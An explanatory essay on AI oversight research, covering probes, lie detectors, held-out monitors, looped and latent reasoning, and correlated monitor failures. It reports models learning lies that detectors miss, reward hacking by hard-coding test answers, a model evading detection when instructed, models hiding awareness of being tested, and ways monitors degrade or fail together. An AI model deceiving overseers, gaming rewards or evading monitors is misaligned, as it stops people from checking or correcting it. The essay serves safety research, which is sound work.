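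Another option is to leave the concept in the activations and penalise the model for relying on it. A model that screens job applications might represent an applicant's gender, but its decision should not change when that representation changes. Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy with such a penalty in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a refitted linear probe could still detect the sycophancy afterwards. The researchers work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in such methods, so independent replication would be valuable.

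### Three conditions for honesty

FAR.AI had already tested a frozen copy in a setting that rewarded lying. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Because the prompt contains the truth, researchers can check each reply without a lie detector.

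They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. A truthful reply was worth 1 point, a lie that the probe caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. These values stand for human graders who like a pleasing lie unless an alarm prompts them to look more closely. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

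With *t* = 0.7, that is −0.1 points, compared with 1 for telling the truth. But a model that tells only lies the probe misses still earns 2 points.

The researchers found three conditions that favoured honesty:

- The detector caught most lies. Under reinforcement learning, models lied in more than 85% of replies when the detector's true-positive rate was below roughly 70–75%. With a rate of 95%, one model lied in only 8%.
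- The model had little opportunity to explore. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse replies, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. The reinforcement learning method had the model write several new replies to each question, which gave it many chances to find lies that earned a high reward.
- A strong penalty kept the model close to an honest reference model. With a detection rate of about 70%, lying fell towards zero as this penalty increased. With a weak penalty, about 90% of replies were undetected lies.

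Either a sufficiently accurate detector or a sufficiently strong penalty was enough for reinforcement learning to produce honest models. The advantage of direct preference optimization (DPO) may partly reflect weaker learning. Its models lied about as often as the labels favoured lies, as if they had learned how often to lie but not which lies would succeed.

The detector in this study read the original model's activations, so its failure came from the text the trained models wrote, not from changes in their activations. Using a frozen copy therefore prevents failures caused by changed activations but not those caused by changed text. Fel and colleagues got a good result with a frozen copy, but it may not carry over to tasks where an undetected lie earns more reward than the truth.

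In one failed case, the model lied in 93% of its replies, and nearly all the scores were below the threshold used in training. Many were still well above the scores of truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the lies, but with more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, simulated graders and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds probably won't apply elsewhere. More capable models may also learn from fewer successful lies, which would raise the detection rate a developer needs.

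### Pressure from selecting data and models

Cundy and Gleave's detector influenced training only through the labels, not as a term in the loss, but this still produced models whose lies the detector missed. Developers can create similar pressure by using a probe to filter training data or choose which replies to reward, or by discarding models that fail an audit, even if they don't think of this as training on the readout.

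Using a readout in training isn't always harmful. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the reply that a toxicity probe scored lowest over the one the probe scored highest. For comparison, they trained another copy using a text classifier instead of the probe to choose the replies.

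| Method of choosing replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The probes worked better on the models trained with probes than on the one trained with the text classifier. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers describe the results as noisy. Still, they cast doubt on the assumption that developers can keep a probe accurate simply by leaving it out of training.

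Using a readout to reject whole models selects less strongly for fooling it than training against it does. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines a developer whose training methods produce an aligned model 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones and nine of the 90 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains each model until it passes, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

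The calculation assumes that each new model is an independent attempt. If the developer uses the test results to decide what to try next, the process becomes more like training on the test. Even with independent attempts, every misaligned model that remains has already passed the test, so running it again may reveal nothing new.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on LessWrong, works out how much good training must do to justify this risk. The post divides possible models into aligned ones, schemers that a monitor can detect, and schemers that it can't, where a schemer is a model that hides its bad goals. Suppose their probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If training removes the detectable schemers and changes nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises to 0.75, but the chance of an undetectable schemer also rises, from 0.1 to 0.25:

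$$\frac{P(\text{undetectable})}{P(\text{aligned})+P(\text{undetectable})}=\frac{0.1}{0.3+0.1}=0.25$$

To avoid this increase, training must also raise the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by a factor *R* of at least

$$R\ge 1+\frac{P(\text{detectable})}{P(\text{aligned})}=1+\frac{0.6}{0.3}=3$$

Nobody can yet measure these probabilities for a real model. But the formula suggests that developers should be more wary of training on a monitor if it detects scheming in many separately trained models, because training could then turn more detectable schemers into undetectable ones.

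A readout can also end up in training by accident. OpenAI found that some of its graders had been able to see models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judges that OpenAI has moderately strong evidence that this did no important damage, since a measure of how easily monitors could use the chains of thought stayed fairly constant. The same mistake could happen with activations if a probe's scores fed into a reward or a data filter without the monitoring team knowing.

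### Held-out readouts

If the probe used in training stops flagging the behaviour but a held-out readout still flags it, the developer has reason to suspect that the behaviour remains. If both stop flagging it, the behaviour may have stopped, or both readouts may have stopped detecting it.

*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post about work at Aether Research, measures how often readouts fail together. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks where it could earn the reward by hard-coding the answer to a test instead of solving the problem. In most runs, they also penalised the model according to one monitor's suspicion score. The monitors were two probes, both reading a frozen copy of the model, and several language-model monitors based on a weak model and a strong one.

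Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors considerably worse at separating cheating from honest code, perhaps more than it harmed the other probe. Training against the weak monitors damaged the probes. The strong monitors were much harder to fool, and training against them seemed to improve most of the others. The error bars are wide, and the results come from one model and one kind of task, so the individual comparisons are tentative. Still, the results show that a readout can become less accurate even if it isn't used in training.

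In one run, a strong monitor's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810, although the model had trained only against a weak one. The strong monitor still gave cheating answers high suspicion scores. But the model had also started writing differently about its code in honest answers, and the monitor's scores for those rose too. The probes and weak monitors could no longer distinguish cheating from honest answers at all.

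In other runs, a held-out monitor gave cheating lower scores than before but still ranked it above honest work. This seemed to be the more common problem, and a new threshold could fix it, as it can after an ordinary update.

Taylor and colleagues advise that a held-out source should not share the training source's weaknesses. This advice is hard to follow because few pairs of sources have been tested. Taylor says one of the most useful projects for outside researchers is to find out which monitoring methods tend to fail together. Until more is known, a second probe trained on similar data is probably a weaker check than a different kind of readout combined with direct tests of behaviour.

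Checking the held-out readout a few times during training can reveal gradual damage early enough to stop the run. But if the developer adjusts the training after each check until the readout looks good, the readout is no longer held out.

### Whether to train on internals at all

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to interpret how it was produced. Those methods reveal misbehaviour that doesn't show in the output, and training on them teaches the model to hide that misbehaviour from them too. The benefit is also uncertain, because the developer may have lost the best evidence of whether the training worked. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

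One argument for training on a probe is that all alignment training uses imperfect proxies for good behaviour. Rewarding replies that look honest also rewards lies that look honest, and a probe may be able to tell them apart. The same essay tentatively favours training on some proxies and reserving others for evaluation, and it suggests that strong and varied proxies are safer to train on. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, similarly argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others in reserve.

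The experiments count against an absolute ban on training on internals. Several models improved while remaining readable, and training on outputs alone damaged Wehner and Fritz's probes more than training on probes did. But the evidence is weakest for models that conceal their goals, where training on internals would be most useful. Developers can see harmful and toxic replies in the text, so they can check whether training worked, and they have other ways to reduce such replies. They may have no such check for concealed goals. For now, there is a good case for training on internals in research, but not for relying on it to remove deception from a frontier model.

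A decisive experiment would need a hidden behaviour that researchers can verify without a readout, such as a goal they have planted. They could train one copy of the model on a readout and another on outputs alone until both looked equally well behaved. They would then measure how much hidden behaviour remained in each copy and how much of it held-out and freshly trained readouts could detect. If the copy trained on the readout had less hidden behaviour than the other, and the readouts still detected what was left, developers would have good reason to train on internals. If the behaviour survived and the readouts missed it, Mowshowitz's rule would be safer. Successful training leaves few bad cases to test a readout on, so the researchers would also need copies that deliberately preserved the behaviour. Training would have to run far longer than Libon and colleagues' 50 steps for the results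 to be good evidence about reinforcement learning at the scale developers now use.

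## Model changes that could remove the signal, and how far other checks can compensate

Developers who never train on a readout could still lose it by changing how their models work, for example by introducing hidden reasoning, vector memories or weights that change in use. Taylor and colleagues include all three among more than twenty threats to oversight, which they drew from their 25 interviews, a literature review and their own analysis. The list covers behaviour, chains of thought, activations and circuits, memory, and training for honesty.

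They consider white-box methods a promising but still immature backstop. Taylor explains that their forecasts cover only the period before AI systems fully automate AI research, and that "likely" means a 55–75% chance. UK AISI adds that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A current model can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token, because the activations pass through each layer once. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results as text and read them back. A latent-reasoning model would feed an internal vector back in instead, so it could take hundreds of steps without writing anything.

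Someone reading the chain of thought would then see only the answer, but a probe would still have vectors to score. Experts labelled users' requests for the Gemini probes, and those labels would work just as well for a probe on a latent-reasoning model. Deception probes would be harder to rebuild. Cooney and colleagues used chains of thought to establish which statements were lies, and without that text researchers would need other evidence of what the model believed. They would also have to determine which hidden steps to read, since the fifth and the fiftieth might encode the same concept differently.

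Researchers could still patch a vector from one run into another and see whether the answer changed, but they would have difficulty choosing which vectors to swap. In the sentences about Mary and John, the tenth token of one matches the tenth token of the other. Two hidden chains of reasoning don't line up this way, and the model might reach the same intermediate result at step 12 in one run and step 30 in the other. An attribution graph covers the computation behind one token, so explaining an answer that took 100 hidden steps could require roughly 100 linked graphs.

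The experts disagreed about whether such designs will replace text-based reasoning, and people also disagree about how much these designs would hide. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, one reader thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of control will reason in ways people can't observe. Another expected hidden reasoning to stay partly interpretable, either because existing methods would still work or because developers would allow only forms they could inspect. A third suspected that moving to hidden reasoning would reduce visibility less than training written reasoning to satisfy a monitor would.

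### Looped models

A looped model is an intermediate case. It still writes tokens, but it runs the same layers several times before each one. A 24-layer model that makes four passes puts each token through 96 layers of computation while storing only 24 layers of weights. OpenAI has begun to use a version of this idea, called recurrent depth, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026).

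The change in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, seems modest. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that the depth of the model's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which dates from 2023. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers does not itself hide a model's chain of thought. A model that computes more per token may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but a model that is simply larger may also need fewer.

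The best direct evidence on readouts comes from Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*. They studied Ouro, a family of small looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and varied the number of passes from one to eight. The model had two tasks: judging whether an answer to a question was safe, and judging whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. For each task, they also trained linear probes on 16,000 labelled examples, using activations from a layer 80% of the way up.

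With more passes, the models' own judgements generally improved, while the probes slowly became less accurate. The gap in accuracy between the two therefore narrowed partly because the probes got worse. The information may have moved to a layer the researchers didn't read, or into a form that a weighted sum can't pick up, rather than disappeared. Chen and colleagues caution that they tested only one implementation of looping.

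In their second experiment, the researchers added vectors for 50 concepts to the activations, one at a time and in different passes, and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought and what it was about. The models identified the concept more accurately only when it was added in the last pass. An early injection might still have influenced the output in ways the model couldn't report. Even so, a researcher who suppresses a feature in an early pass and sees no change should be slower to conclude that the feature is irrelevant.

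Looping also adds work for anyone using probes or circuits. Whoever trains a probe has to choose a pass as well as a layer. Some looped designs give different tokens different numbers of passes, so a probe fitted to the fourth pass would have nothing to read at a token that stopped after two. Circuit analysis gets harder because an attention head might do one job on the first pass and another on the third. Sweeping every layer and position of the 14-token sentence about Mary and John took 168 patched runs on a 12-layer model. If that model made four passes, the sweep would take 672 runs.

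### Memories and weights that change in use

AI agents currently keep their long-term notes mostly as text, which an overseer can search. If a model stored vectors instead, a probe on the residual stream could detect a memory only while the model was using it. To find a stored plan, an auditor would have to get the model to recall it or train a readout on the memory vectors themselves, which may encode concepts differently from ordinary activations. A natural language autoencoder might be able to describe the memory vectors, but only after training on vectors of that kind.

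Vector memories would also complicate investigations. Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying a transcript can replace stored activations, but this works only because the text and the weights determine the activations. Once a memory vector also affects the activations, investigators need a copy of the memory as it was at the time of the incident.

If a model's weights kept changing, staleness would be a permanent problem instead of an occasional one. Suppose a company gave 10,000 customers their own copies of a model, and each copy updated itself every night. Shire and Kim reset a probe's threshold with 1,000 stored benign prompts. Doing this for one probe on every copy would mean running ten million prompts a day. The company could test a sample of the copies, but it might miss the few that had changed most. An advantage of frequent small updates is that the company could store each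 night's activations and align them with the next night's before the differences became large.

A circuit analysis would be even harder to keep current, because someone would have to repeat the interventions on each copy. For most deployments, the realistic choice would be to examine the version released to customers and limit how much the copies could differ from it.

### Concepts with no human counterpart

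Every probe depends on a label that people can assign. A model that manages an electricity grid might base its decisions on categories that no engineer has named, so nobody could collect labelled examples of them in advance. A probe for the nearest human concept, such as "risk of overload", might work well until a situation fit either that concept or the model's category but not both.

Circuit methods would lose less, because researchers can intervene on a feature without knowing what it means. A transcoder could still find the feature, and researchers could suppress it and record which decisions changed. That might be enough to show that one decision depended on the feature, but not to judge whether the model was pursuing an acceptable goal.

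Descriptions in English would probably be the most misleading, since the verbaliser has to write something even if no English phrase fits. The reconstruction should get worse as less of the activation can be described, which could serve as a warning sign. The autoencoders for three Claude models already left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. If that share grew from one model to the next under the same training, it would suggest that the activations were becoming harder to put into words, though it could also mean that the models were representing more detail.

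According to Taylor, experts still disagree about how extensive non-human concepts are in models and what impact they have. Anthropic published related evidence in July. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. This suggests that a readout limited to what the model can express would cover only a small part of its computation, though the processing it can't report on may still involve familiar concepts, as the Texas step in the Dallas example did.

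### Less informative chains of thought

Chains of thought have been losing value for oversight even without hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Citing the same card, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline holds for most output lengths.

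Astra can also control the content of its reasoning text much better than Sol. On OpenAI's measure, Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Forkast. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its concern is based largely on tests with such instructions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra therefore seems better behaved, but it also seems harder to check, which makes the improvement somewhat harder to confirm.

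Pachocki attributes the downward trend to causes other than architecture. If he is right, keeping models' reasoning in text will not be enough to keep it informative.

The evidence from Anthropic's models is less direct. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also found that the model often recognised when it was being tested but did not always say so.

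Anthropic has a white-box measure of whether the newer Mythos 5.2, which is better at solving problems without written reasoning, recognises tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model may also have mentioned the test in some of the 43%, so the figure doesn't measure what the chain of thought leaves out.

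These trends increase the demand for white-box monitoring. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said at Astra's release that it would have to strengthen its monitoring and named activation monitoring as one option. But probes don't become more accurate when the alternative gets worse, and they may become harder to validate. The best current tests of lie detectors use lies revealed by a model's chain of thought. If a model reveals fewer lies this way, there are fewer test cases, and those that remain are probably the easier ones.

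A probe's score is also less persuasive than a transcript that anyone can read. Taylor and colleagues count chains of thought among the evidence most likely to convince decision-makers to act.

### The case for imperfect defences

In May 2025, Nanda disputed a common argument for interpretability that he had once accepted. The argument is that developers should rely on reading a model's internals to find out whether it is aligned, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder.

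Nanda accepts the criticism of black-box methods but thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. The tools have inherent errors, superposition makes it difficult to separate concepts, and researchers can't easily prove that something is absent, so they may find no deception in a model because they missed it. Nanda also doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He concludes that, without a breakthrough, neither approach is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe).

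One reply in the comments proposes a way around the problem of proving absence. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. The objection was that researchers might understand that part less well than they thought. A reconstruction built from labelled features can carry extra information in the exact values of the activations, or in features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest.

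Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. It can catch some things that other methods miss, and it can make black-box tests more informative, as Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later did. He thinks it is especially worthwhile for powerful systems short of superintelligence, which should be easier to evaluate and control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

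This position is easier to defend than relying on interpretability alone, and most of the evidence on probes and circuits supports it. Its case for chain-of-thought monitoring, which Nanda would probably have ranked above interpretability as an easier way to make progress, now looks weaker. Several readers doubted at the time that such monitoring would last, and Astra's results strengthen those doubts.

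How much the other defences can contribute depends partly on three more questions that divide the experts UK AISI interviewed:

- **Watching actions.** Some think that monitoring what a model does, and blocking or reversing suspicious actions, could prevent most harm. If so, a missed lie matters less. The method is weakest where a harmful action looks like an ordinary one.
- **Test scenarios.** Experts disagree about how much developers can learn from scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The more often models recognise such tests, the more valuable readouts of test awareness become.
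- **Training for oversight.** A developer can train a model to be honest or to report its own misconduct, but that behaviour might hold only in situations that resemble the training.

### When monitors fail together

Nanda hopes that interpretability will supply a signal whose errors differ from those of black-box methods. How much a second monitor helps depends heavily on that difference. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10% still do.

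Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is each monitor's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. For 1,000 harmful actions and *p* = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between monitors' misses nearly triples the number of harmful actions that get through. Correlation also makes adding more monitors less effective than expected. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%. But if the second misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses 80% of what both missed, together they miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%.

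A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 1% of harmless actions, and either one can raise the alarm, the combined rate is almost 2%. To return to 1%, the developer would have to raise the thresholds, and both monitors would miss more harmful actions. A fair test would compare how many harmful actions the pair and the better monitor alone catch at the same overall rate of false alarms.

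Correlated misses often have a shared cause. For example, in 90 of the 1,000 harmful actions, the model might have no internal representation of doing anything wrong. Its chain of thought would contain nothing suspicious and a deception probe would have nothing to detect, so both monitors would miss all 90. If each monitor also missed ten of the other 910, independently, each would have a miss rate of 10%. Together they would still miss about 90 of the 1,000, because nearly all their misses would be the same cases.

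Such cases are plausible. Taylor thinks overseers can currently catch most deliberate misbehaviour and find most hidden goals that a model is aware of having. Problems that a model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch, and Taylor's examples include the most difficult sandbagging models that researchers have built.

Building the monitor from a copy of the model can also cause both to fail for the same reason. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes models that researchers fine-tuned to keep a word secret. The post reports that activation oracles trained on those models' activations could find the word but would not reveal it either, even though they had white-box evidence. Similarly, if a language model labels the training data for a probe and then serves as the second-stage reviewer, its misreadings of the policy will affect both the probe and the review.

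Few studies have directly measured the correlation between white-box and black-box monitors. *Activation Monitoring* reports the most encouraging result, that simple probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors, but developers can't infer from this what to expect from a model that conceals its goals. Work at Aether Research is less encouraging, because training against probes also weakened monitors that read text. Such training may therefore make previously uncorrelated errors correlated.

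Measuring the correlation for serious misconduct would require many verified cases, which developers don't have. In a sample of 30 cases, two independent monitors that each miss 10% would most likely share no misses, but two monitors whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 would also share none about 18% of the time. A developer who saw no shared misses therefore could not safely conclude that the monitors were independent. Developers could plant misbehaviour to get more cases, but they would risk measuring the correlation on problems that are easier to detect than real ones.

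### Preserving evidence

Taylor and his co-authors recommend using a variety of existing methods now, because doing so could probably have prevented some past failures of oversight. They also want developers to state which properties of a model their safety claims depend on, keep measuring those properties and forecast whether they will last. For a deception probe, developers could report its accuracy on each new release and how that accuracy would change if the next model reasoned in hidden states.

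They advise designing models to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible. However, a looped or latent-reasoning model may do the same work with fewer tokens, so a developer that follows this advice could fall behind one that doesn't. Pachocki said he had published Astra's approximate depth to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. If developers published how much computation their models can do between written tokens, outsiders could check whether such a race had begun.

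Developers should also keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. For a model with vector memories or changing weights, that would mean taking regular snapshots of them.
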